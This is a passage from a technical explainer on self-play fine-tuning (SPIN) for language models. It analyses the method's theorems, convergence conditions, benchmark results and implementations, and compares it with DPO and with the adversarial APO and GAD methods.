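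Because SPIN needs no preference pairs, a developer can run it straight after SFT and still use labelled preferences later. Chen and colleagues tried this by taking the model from SPIN's fourth round and running DPO on it with about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. The leaderboard average rose from 63.16 to 64.05. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 54.90 to 60.07, while the score on school mathematics problems fell by one point. The model evidently learned something from the judged pairs that it had not learned from four rounds of training against the targets, though this was a single run.

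A model trained with DPO directly after SFT averaged 61.31, between SPIN's 60.80 after one round and 62.12 after two.

Chen and colleagues also point out that DPO fits a fixed set of preferences in a single run, while SPIN is iterative by design because each new model supplies new rejected responses. This difference is more in how people usually run the two methods than in the mathematics. DPO can also run in rounds if it gets newly labelled pairs, and Chen and colleagues cite two projects that did this.

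Chen and colleagues' remaining reason for distinguishing SPIN from DPO is the choice of loss. SPIN's derivation works with any convex, decreasing function, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$, which gives no gradient once a pair's margin $m$ reaches one. SPIN resembles DPO only with the logistic loss, but Chen and colleagues chose that loss, so this freedom doesn't distinguish the version they tested from DPO.

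SPIN's labels also record only whether a response came from the target data or the model, while DPO's record a judgement about quality. Two responses from the same model can differ in quality, so an annotator can always give DPO something to learn from. If the model's responses had exactly the same distribution as the targets, nothing in the text could predict SPIN's labels, and SPIN would have nothing left to learn even if half of the responses were excellent and half were poor. In this sense SPIN is a form of imitation learning, and its two main theorems describe how the imitation ends and how fast it proceeds.

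### What the theorems prove

Theorem 5.2 in Chen and colleagues' paper concerns the point at which training stops changing the model. It assumes that the loss function $\ell$ is convex, never increases and slopes downwards at zero. It also assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. The theorem then has two parts:

- If $\pi_t$ already equals $p_{\text{data}}$, no other weights give a lower loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$.
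- If $\pi_t$ differs from $p_{\text{data}}$, there is some value of $\lambda$ for which other weights do give a lower loss.

The proof of the first part relies on symmetry. When targets and model responses come from the same distribution, any two responses are equally likely to appear in either order. If a new model gives them a margin of $m$ in one order, it gives them $-m$ in the other, and the average loss is $\tfrac12[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)]$. Because $\ell$ is convex, this average is never less than $\ell(0)$, the loss of the unchanged model (about 0.693 for the logistic loss).

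For the second part, Chen and colleagues take $p_{\text{data}}$ itself as the candidate for the new policy and ask what happens to its loss as $\lambda$ rises from zero. The loss starts at $\ell(0)$, and its initial slope is

$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})\big],$$

averaged over prompts. The bracket is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so the slope is negative. For a small enough $\lambda$, moving to $p_{\text{data}}$ therefore beats staying put.

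The theorem is narrower than Chen and colleagues' reading of it, which is that optimisation stops only when the model matches the targets. The value of $\lambda$ in the second part depends on the current model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one fixed value will work throughout. It also identifies a point where optimisation stops without showing that successive rounds get closer to it.

Theorem 5.4 is more specific. It assumes the logistic loss, supposes that training finds the global minimum, and requires that a language model can represent the resulting distribution. Under these conditions, the next model is

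$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Responses that are more common among the targets than in the model's output gain probability relative to those that are less common, and $\lambda$ controls by how much.

An example with only two possible answers, A and B, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the targets are A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the model gives each answer half the time. A pair then has A as the target and B as the model's response with probability $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The reverse happens with probability $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. In the remaining half of the pairs, both responses are the same and the loss stays at 0.693 whatever the model does. The best margin for A over B therefore minimises

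$$0.4\,\ell(m) + 0.1\,\ell(-m),$$

and the minimum lies at $m=\log(0.4/0.1)=\log 4$, about 1.39. The general proof does this for every possible pair of responses. The best margin is always the logarithm of how many times more often the pair occurs in one order than in the other.

Because the margin is $\lambda$ times the change in the log-odds of A against B, those log-odds must rise by $(\log 4)/\lambda$. The targets' own odds are four to one and the model started at even odds, so a $\lambda$ of one takes the model exactly where it should go. Other values fall short or overshoot:

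| $\lambda$ | Probabilities of A and B after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999, 0.000001 | almost 0, almost 1 |

With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the model overshoots the target distribution in the first round and returns to its starting point in the second. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, nearly all the probability goes first to A and then to B.

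### When the exact recursion converges

The pattern in the table holds for any two responses. Let $e_t$ be the error in the model's log-odds:

$$e_t = \log\frac{\pi_t(A\mid x)}{\pi_t(B\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(A\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(B\mid x)}.$$

Taking logarithms in Theorem 5.4 and subtracting the expression for B from the one for A removes the normalising constant, which leaves

$$e_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)e_t.$$

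This recursion and the threshold it implies follow directly from Chen and colleagues' theorem, although they don't state either. The error shrinks each round only if $1-1/\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda$ to be greater than 0.5. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the model approaches the target distribution from one side. Between 0.5 and 1, it overshoots by less each round. At exactly 0.5, it alternates around the target without getting closer, and below 0.5 the swings grow.

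Li and colleagues prove a related result about the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. When $\lambda$ is at least one, each exact round multiplies this divergence by at most $1-1/\lambda$. In the example with $\lambda=2$, this guarantees that the divergence at least halves, but it falls further, from 0.193 to 0.044. Their proof requires $z^{1/\lambda}$ to be concave, which it isn't when $\lambda$ is below one, so the proof doesn't cover values between 0.5 and one, where the log-odds still converge.

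Neither result covers most of SPIN's published training. According to the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 in the first three rounds and 5.0 in the fourth, and 0.1 is also the default in their code. At 0.1, an exact round multiplies the error by −9, so three such rounds would multiply it by −729. The fourth round, with a factor of 0.8, would then reduce the error by only a fifth.

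The mixing of old and new pairs doesn't rescue the recursion either. If half of the rejected responses come from $\pi_{t-1}$, the average of the two models replaces $\pi_t$ inside the bracket in Theorem 5.4. Close to the target distribution, the error then follows approximately

$$e_{t+1} \approx e_t - \frac{e_t + e_{t-1}}{2\lambda},$$

which again dies away only for $\lambda$ above 0.5.

These equations describe training that reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and real training evidently stops well before that. If the real runs had followed the equations, the models would have become useless after a round or two, but the leaderboard average rose in every round, from 58.14 before SPIN to 63.16 after the fourth.

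### Why real training stops short

In each round, the policy starts at $\pi_t$ and moves in small steps. In the two-answer example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct log-odds are 1.39, but the minimum of the loss is at 13.9. A model starting from even odds therefore passes the correct distribution a tenth of the way to the minimum. If training ends near that point, the result is good, even though the theorem implies a very bad result for the same $\lambda$.

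The average loss does not level off when the model reaches the right place. As the log-odds pass 1.39, its slope is still 88% of its initial value, so the number of steps and the learning rate determine where the model ends up. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs per round, with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ in the first two rounds and $10^{-7}$ in the last two. These settings limit how far the policy can move, much as a larger $\lambda$ does in the theory.

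At the first step of a round, $\lambda$ doesn't affect the direction of training. Every pair has a weight of 0.5, and the rejected responses come from the policy itself. The gradient of a policy's log-probability, averaged over its own samples, is zero, so the rejected responses contribute nothing on average and the first step is an ordinary SFT step scaled by $\lambda/2$. This scaling matters little with RMSProp, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues used, because RMSProp divides each gradient by its recent typical size. SPIN departs from SFT as the policy moves and the fixed set of rejected responses stops being a representative sample of its output. The exact recursion, by contrast, assumes that $\lambda$ determines the full distance the policy moves.

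Theory and practice also differ because the dataset is finite. In the two-answer example, the loss has a minimum at a definite margin because some pairs occur in the reverse order, and the loss on those pairs rises as the margin grows. A real prompt comes with one target and one sampled response, often hundreds of words long, and the same two texts practically never appear in the reverse order. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore keep widening the margin on every training pair, bringing the loss ever closer to zero. The printed algorithm sets the new weights to those that minimise the loss on these pairs, but in that case no such weights exist, so each round needs some other stopping rule.

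The pairs also don't determine where the lost probability goes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* illustrates this for DPO with three responses. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives none to the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A policy can minimise the DPO loss by giving the second response no probability, the first a small amount, and the third the rest, even though no pair includes the third. SPIN's loss has the same form, so it also allows such a solution, though the small learning rate and the starting point at $\pi_t$ make it unlikely in practice.

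Chen and colleagues tested whether longer training in the first round helped. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs. Further epochs brought small gains and no decline, so the model showed no obvious sign of overshooting. However, five of the six leaderboard tests are multiple-choice, and a model could keep its score on them even if its full responses became much less varied.

The replication by Shen and colleagues used even less training. They kept the coefficient at 0.1 but ran a single round of 400 steps with 64 pairs each, starting from the pre-trained Mistral 7B instead of an SFT model. The resulting model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.77 for their own SFT model and the 6.78 that Chen and colleagues reported for SPIN after three rounds. The 0.27-point lead over SFT is modest, since Shen and colleagues treat a difference of 0.11 on this benchmark as noise. Still,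 a short run with a coefficient far below 0.5 produced a usable model, whereas exactly minimising the loss would have put nearly all the probability on a few responses.

With a larger $\lambda$ of 5.0, the margin in the worked example reaches 0.9 after the target's log-probability rises by only 0.1 and that of the model's response falls by 0.08. The pair's weight drops to 0.289 after changes fifty times smaller than those needed at 0.1, so the loss itself keeps the policy close to $\pi_t$. Chen and colleagues switched to 5.0 in the fourth round because the model was by then close to convergence, and they argue that a larger coefficient makes training more stable at that stage. The exact recursion supports their argument, since a coefficient of 5.0 removes a fifth of the remaining error in each round and never overshoots.

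## Running self-play fine-tuning for several rounds

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a model that had already been through one epoch (one full pass) of SFT on UltraChat200k. They used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and trained for two epochs per round, with these settings:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
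| Peak learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Coefficient $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Hours generating responses | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Hours training | 4.32 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |

In each round after the first, the model also trains on the previous round's pairs. Chen and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a maximum length of 2,048 tokens and the RMSProp optimiser without weight decay in every round. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 10% of the steps. They number the rounds from zero in their paper and code, so "iteration 3" is the fourth round.

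The whole run took about 36 hours on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, and generating the responses accounted for only 16% of that. Reusing the previous round's pairs adds more time, because it doubles the training time of every round after the first.

### Where the gains came from

The average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, but the six tests contributed very unequally:

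| Test | Before SPIN | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| ARC (school science) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
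| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of the total gain. Winogrande and MMLU scores ended slightly lower than they started, so SPIN didn't add general knowledge, at least as MMLU measures it.

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. However, they cut the learning rate to a fifth in the third round and raised the coefficient fiftyfold in the fourth, and both changes keep the policy closer to where it was. The later gains might have shrunk for that reason alone. A fourth round with the first round's settings would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

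The last gain is also too small to distinguish from noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 39% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The average of all six tests has a standard error of roughly half a point, and somewhat less when two similar models answer the same questions. The first two rounds clearly improved the average, but the fourth may not have.

The MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and then 6.78 over the first three rounds. Chen and colleagues give no figure for the fourth. The starting score is low. Shen and colleagues cite 6.64 for the SFT version of Zephyr, which was also trained from Mistral 7B on UltraChat, and their own SFT model reached 6.77 after three epochs. Three rounds of SPIN therefore raised a weak checkpoint to about the level that other teams reached with SFT. This makes the 0.84-point gain less impressive, although the teams may have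 graded the answers differently.

### What the leaderboard could not measure

Only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer. The scores on the five multiple-choice tests depend on the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and these scores can improve without the model writing more accurate answers.

Chen and colleagues print sample outputs for a prompt that asks how the economic growth of Horsham, a town in southern England, compares with that of nearby towns. The target response disclaims access to current data and suggests official statistics. After three rounds, the model's response also opens with a disclaimer about recent data, but then cites a 2019 PwC report and gives growth forecasts of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the south-east. Nothing in the prompt supports these figures. The model had learned to give the disclaimer but not to leave out unsupported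 figures, even though its TruthfulQA score had risen by 11 points.

In a more encouraging example, the SFT model wrongly answers yes when asked whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place. After one round, the model still answers yes and adds an invented story about the institute moving. It answers correctly after the second and third rounds.

Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard. The results are for a seven-billion-parameter model from early 2024 that had been through SFT but no preference training. They don't show whether SPIN would improve a current model that has already had a lot of both.

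### SPIN against DPO with judged pairs

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a DPO model trained on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. On the leaderboard average, the DPO model scored higher than SPIN did after one round but lower than it did after two. SPIN trailed after one round only because of TruthfulQA, where DPO led by six points. SPIN was already about 1.5 points ahead on both GSM8K and MMLU, and the two models were practically level on the other three tests. The second round closed the gap on TruthfulQA.

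SPIN matches DPO on the leaderboard but not on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation. Shen and colleagues' SPIN model scored 7.04, while SFT followed by DPO scored 7.60, a gain over their SFT model about three times as large as SPIN's. The published Zephyr model trained with DPO scored 7.34, compared with 6.78 for SPIN's third round. DPO used new prompts and responses as well as GPT-4's judgements, so the judgements may not explain its whole lead.

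Chen and colleagues report an average of 64.05 for the model that received DPO after four rounds of SPIN, but the six scores they print for it average 64.74, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint.

### More pairs, more epochs or another round

To test the effect of dataset size, Chen and colleagues trained the first round for one epoch on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 pairs. Each increase improved the leaderboard average, whereas extra epochs of SFT had added less than 1%. But the larger SPIN datasets also meant more training steps. With 64 pairs in a batch, one epoch takes about 220 steps on the smallest set and 780 on the largest, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model benefited from more varied pairs or from more steps.

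In another ablation, extending the first round with more epochs on its 50,000 pairs never matched the second round's score, which Chen and colleagues take as proof that SPIN needs to be iterative. The result does show that a new round has a benefit beyond that of repeating the old data. But a new round both adds fresh rejected responses and resets the reference policy, which restores the full gradient on every pair. A run that reset the reference policy while keeping the old pairs would show how much the fresh responses matter, and it would save the compute needed to generate them.

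### Three public implementations

The code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released keeps the fixed ranking and includes a script, a dataset and a model checkpoint for each of the four rounds. The datasets first uploaded were wrong, and the team replaced them on 4 April 2024. The SFT checkpoint on Hugging Face has changed since the experiments, so anyone reproducing the results needs either the older version or newly generated data. Otherwise, training would pair the targets with another model's responses. The general configuration defaults to three epochs per round, while the paper used two.

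NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner toolkit also keeps the fixed ranking but, unlike the original code, doesn't reuse pairs from the previous round. NVIDIA's guide to running the method, *Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*, reports better results from one round of one epoch than from the longer schedule. The developers found that later rounds overfitted quickly and that a higher coefficient helped, but not enough. They suspect that the missing older pairs may be part of the reason. For seven-billion-parameter models, they recommend batches of 64 because larger ones gave worse results, and they also had success with a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$. According to a May 2025 notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA NeMo-Aligner*, NVIDIA no longer actively maintains the toolkit and directs users to its successor, NeMo RL.

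The third implementation, in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, shares SPIN's name but drops the fixed ranking. verl's *Recipe* (2025) explains that the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a rule or a reward model picks the preferred and rejected responses from among them. The worked example trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a rule that ranks the answers. This is online DPO, in which new preference labels arrive throughout training, so its results provide little evidence about whether SPIN works. A developer who wants the original method should check where the preferred response comes from before choosing any software called SPIN.

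### Formulas, database queries and images

Since 2025, researchers have tried SPIN on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the original version has done poorly. In *FormulaSPIN*, Xie (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas, using almost the same schedule as Chen and colleagues. After SFT, 68.2% of the model's formulas matched the target exactly. Plain SPIN raised this share to 68.5% in the first round and 71.9% in the second, but the share fell to 71.1% in the third and 70.6% in the fourth.

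SPIN can train the model away from a right answer, because many different formulas are correct. If the target is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, for example, SPIN treats the model's formula as the rejected response. Xie estimates that 15 to 20% of the model's formulas were equivalent to the target in this way. That figure may understate the damage, because a pair has no effect on training when the model reproduces the target word for word, since the two implicit rewards are then always equal. In Xie's first-round counts, 71.4% of the generated formulas were exact copies and 83.9% gave the right result. About 44% of the pairs that could affect training would therefore have had a correct formula as the rejected response.

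Xie's modified version runs every formula and gives equivalent ones at most a quarter of the normal weight. It also discards exact copies and formulas that fail to run. Exact matches reached 74.9% after four rounds, and the share of formulas with the right result rose to 87.1%, versus 82.4% for plain SPIN and 81.1% for SFT.

Plain SPIN did more harm in *SPFT-SQL* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which trained six models to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On BIRD, a benchmark of difficult queries, all six models scored lower after SPIN than before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 51.5% to 34.8%, and each additional round of SPIN lowered its score further, whereas SFT raised it to 54.4%. Results on the easier Spider benchmark were mixed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 83.5% to 78.0%, but Llama 3 8B rose from 72.3% to 79.8%, about the same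 as with SFT.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of new questions and to SPIN labelling many correct queries as rejected. Xie, by contrast, argues that two different SQL queries rarely give identical results. Zhang's method runs the queries, removes the penalty on correct ones and adds synthetic training data, and it takes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 61.0% on BIRD. Most of the improvement comes from the synthetic data. The model scores 60.3% with synthetic data and no self-play, and 54.2% with checked self-play and no synthetic data. Checking the answers prevented the collapse, but self-play was then only about as good as SFT.

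SPIN-Diffusion adapts SPIN to image generators, using the model's own images as the rejected examples. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) used it as a baseline for a newer method.

### When to stop

On the eight-GPU machine, the first round of the original experiment took 2.2 hours for each point gained on the leaderboard. The second took 7.6 hours per point, the third 12 and the fourth 53. These diminishing returns and the results from the other experiments are reasons not to fix the number of rounds in advance. NVIDIA recommends starting with one round and adding a second only if tests on MT-Bench or MMLU justify it.

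A practical rule is to compare each new checkpoint with the previous one on held-out prompts, and to continue only while the gain exceeds the test's standard error. If a round fails, the developer keeps the previous checkpoint. On the leaderboard average, this rule would have kept the third-round model from the original run, which scored 62.97. It would have rejected SPIN altogether for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BIRD. In Xie's experiment, it would have stopped plain SPIN too early, because the first round gained only 0.3 points, less than the standard error of about 0.45, but the second gained another 3.4. A second round is therefore worth trying if the first brings no clear change in either direction. The test should include answers that the model writes itself, and the final evaluation needs different questions, because choosing the best checkpoint on a test inflates its score on that test.

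Training statistics can't replace this comparison. NeMo-Aligner records how often the target has a higher implicit reward than the model's response. This figure should rise during a round, and if it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the run. But NVIDIA warns that the figure's level doesn't correlate with the final MT-Bench or MMLU score, and a model can keep getting better at separating its training pairs while its answers get worse.

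## Training a reward model against the policy

APO scores responses with a separate reward model and alternates between training that model and training the policy. SPIN instead uses the policy's own probabilities as scores.

### The objective and its two constraints

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes the method as a game over a single quantity, the average score of the policy's responses minus the average score of the targets:

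$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) < \eta_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,Q_\phi\big) < \eta_2.$$

The policy maximises this difference and the reward model minimises it. The policy affects only the first average, which it can raise by generating responses that score higher. The reward model can lower the difference by giving the targets higher scores or the policy's responses lower ones.

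The constraint on the policy comes from ordinary RLHF and keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The constraint on the reward model is specific to APO. In it, $P$ is the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and $Q_\phi$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives from the reward model's scores. Without this constraint, the reward model could lower the objective just by recognising GPT-4's style, even if its scores no longer agreed with human choices.

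Nobody knows $P$, but the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_\phi].$$

The first part doesn't depend on the reward model. The second part, including its minus sign, is the ranking loss on human comparisons, so in practice the constraint requires the reward model to keep fitting the original preference pairs.

### The reward-model step

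With the policy frozen, the step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes one or more responses to every prompt that has a target.
2. Each of these responses forms a pair with the target, and the target counts as preferred.
3. The reward model trains on the new pairs and the human ones together.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{APO}}(\phi) = L_{\text{rank}}(\phi;\, \text{new pairs}) + \beta_2\, L_{\text{rank}}(\phi;\, \text{human pairs}).$$

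As in SPIN, the logistic loss replaces the linear difference in the objective. The coefficient $\beta_2$ sets the weight of the human comparisons. In the experiments it had to be fairly large to prevent overfitting to the new pairs.

In the standard version, the reward model is retrained from the pre-trained LLaMA 7B for one epoch in every round. OpenAI's content filter rejected around 5,000 of the requests to GPT-4, and the team filled these gaps in the targets with stock refusals picked at random from a short list. This could make the reward model's task too easy, because it can learn to recognise such texts by their wording alone.

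### The policy step

The reward model is now frozen. The policy writes four responses to each of its own training prompts, and the reward model scores them. Any method that works with scored responses can then update the policy, and the experiments tried three:

- Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response and discards the others.
- RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, penalises the policy whenever a lower-scoring response has a higher log-probability than a better-scoring one. It also includes an SFT term for the best response.
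- DPO uses the scores to form preference pairs and trains on them with its usual loss.

APO's policy loss never includes the target, unlike SPIN's. If a target is worse than the policy's response, SPIN trains the policy directly towards the worse text. In APO, such a target affects the policy only if it makes the reward model rank the policy's own responses in the wrong order.

That order is also the method's weak point. The new pairs compare a target with a policy response, and the human pairs compare two responses from an older assistant. No training pair contains two responses from the current policy, yet the reward model has to rank such pairs in the policy step. APO therefore relies on the reward model generalising from the comparisons it was trained on.

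### One cycle on a single prompt

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The target answer is to blot the stain, dab it with cool water and a little mild soap, and test a hidden corner first. The policy writes four answers. The scores below are invented, and each loss is for one answer paired with the target.

| Response | Score before | Loss before | Score after | Loss after |
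|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 | | 1.9 | |
| A: blot with a cold, damp cloth | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| B: scrub with bleach | 0.2 | 0.37 | −0.5 | 0.09 |
| C: a long, polite answer recommending hot water | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| D: call a professional cleaner | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Before the update, the reward model scores answer C above the target, perhaps because long, polite answers tended to be preferred in its original training data. The pair containing C has the largest loss and so the most influence on training. After the update, the average loss on the four new pairs falls from 0.61 to 0.22.

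The reward model also trains on a human pair. If the preferred response scores 0.5 points higher than the other before the update and 0.6 points higher after it, the loss on that pair falls from 0.47 to 0.44. With $\beta_2 = 2$, the total loss falls from $0.61 + 2\times0.47 = 1.55$ to $0.22 + 2\times0.44 = 1.10$. If the update had reversed the order of the human pair, the second term would have risen.

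The next step is to train the policy. The experiments use separate prompts for the two steps, but this example can reuse the same four answers because the policy hasn't changed. Rejection sampling would have fine-tuned the policy on answer C, the one with hot water, under the old scores, but it uses answer A under the new ones. DPO could take A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. For RRHF, suppose the policy gives A a log-probability of −50 and C one of −42. C now scores lower than A but is more probable, so that pair adds a penalty of 8.

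In the next round, the policy writes fewer answers like C, and the reward model trains on whatever the policy writes instead.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

The Helpful and Harmless dataset has 20,000 queries for the reward model, 66,000 for the policy and 4,700 for testing. The policy training used only the queries from its share, not the human comparisons that came with them, but 10,000 of those comparisons served as a validation set for the reward models. Training started from two seven-billion-parameter policies, both far weaker than current models: Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and Alpaca2, which applies the same recipe to Llama 2.

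A reward model trained only on the 20,000 human pairs picked the preferred response in 63.04% of test pairs. After one APO step, accuracy rose to 66.73% with responses from Alpaca and 67.05% with responses from Alpaca2. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the improvement is too large to be noise alone.

The reward model's calibration got worse. The team grouped the test pairs by the model's predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share of pairs the model got right. The average gap rose from 1.9 percentage points to between 3.3 and 3.7. This may have done little harm, because rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO mostly depend on the order of the scores. Proximal policy optimisation also uses the size of the scores, but the team left it out because it needed too much computation.

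The policies also improved. The table shows results for Alpaca2 after one epoch of training with each method. The score is the average from a judging reward model, under which the original Alpaca2 scored 1.272. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the original Alpaca2 that the trained model won.

| Method | Score without APO | Score with APO | Win rate without APO | Win rate with APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
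| Rejection sampling | 1.582 | 1.623 | 35.78% | 36.43% |
| RRHF | 2.201 | 2.302 | 62.77% | 69.64% |
| DPO | 2.445 | 2.633 | 68.86% | 74.22% |

With DPO, APO's additional wins over Alpaca2 came from ties, which fell from 16.24% to 10.91%, while the share of losses stayed at 14.9%.

One limitation of these results is that the judging reward models were trained on the whole Helpful and Harmless training set, including the 20,000 comparisons used to train APO's reward model. If the annotators behind those comparisons favoured, say, longer answers, the judges and APO's reward model would share that bias.

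The runs without APO also had no access to GPT-4's answers, so the gains in the table could come from those answers rather than from training against the policy.

The most serious limitation is that RRHF and DPO ran for only one epoch. The reward model trained once against the starting policy, and the policy trained once on the resulting scores, so the main results don't test APO's central claim that a reward model can keep up with a changing policy. Only rejection sampling ran for three epochs. Its lead over the version without APO widened with each epoch, which supports the claim, but rejection sampling was the weakest of the three methods.

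The reward models' accuracy is also inconclusive. It rose from 66.73% after the first round to 67.07% and 67.56% after the next two, so nearly all the improvement came before the policy had changed. It was measured on old human comparisons, but the policy step needs accurate rankings of the current policy's responses.

SFT on the golden answers gave Alpaca2 a score of 2.310, lower than the 2.445 from DPO without APO, which didn't use those answers at all. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* concludes that the answers are more useful in APO than as examples for fine-tuning. The DPO scores support this, but the RRHF results are mixed. APO with RRHF scored 2.302 with this judge, just below SFT, but beat SFT with the other judge. A fairer test would let DPO benefit from the same answers by running it on a model already fine-tuned on them.

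### What the ablations show

The team trained several variants of the reward model to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| Reward model | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Human pairs only, trained further | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| New pairs only | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Both, with the linear loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| APO, restarted each round: round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
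| Round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| Round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| APO, updated in sequence: round 1 | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Round 2 | 63.61% | 0.087 |
| Round 3 | 64.23% | 0.093 |

Removing the original preference pairs hurt the reward model most. It then learned only to tell GPT-4's answers from the policy's, and it predicted human choices only slightly better than chance. The model therefore learned little about human preferences from the fixed ranking alone. The team considered this version too poor to use for training a policy.

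Further training on the human pairs alone raised accuracy by half a point and doubled the calibration error, so APO's gain depended on the new pairs rather than on extra training time.

The original objective uses the linear loss, which resembles the loss of a Wasserstein GAN, a type of generative adversarial network that limits how steeply its scoring function can change. APO has no such limit, so the scores can keep growing. This makes the predicted probabilities too extreme, which is consistent with the high calibration error.

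In sequential updating, each round's reward model starts from the previous round's weights instead of from LLaMA 7B. Calibration got worse every round, probably because the model trained repeatedly on the same human pairs. The effect on the policy appeared later. The sequential version produced the highest-scoring policy of all in the second epoch but failed to improve the policy in the third, so a developer who stopped the comparison after two rounds would have chosen the wrong version.

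### Training the discriminator at every step

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the central claim more thoroughly in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a student model on a teacher's answers without human comparisons. A second network, the discriminator, serves the same purpose as APO's reward model. It starts as a copy of the student and trains with the same ranking loss to score the teacher's answers above the student's.

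APO alternates between whole epochs, but GAD updates both networks on every batch. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others. Finally, the discriminator trains on eight pairs, each with the teacher's answer and one of the student's.

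The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the training set had about 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For one warm-up epoch, the student was trained with SFT on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial epochs followed. For evaluation, GPT-4o marked each answer and a reference answer out of ten. The score is the answer's percentage of the two marks' total, so 50 means that both got the same mark.

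| Student | Test prompts from the same source: before / SFT / GAD | Average of three other test sets: before / SFT / GAD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 / 47.5 / 48.9 | 46.0 / 46.2 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 / 49.2 / 50.8 | 48.3 / 48.3 / 50.0 |
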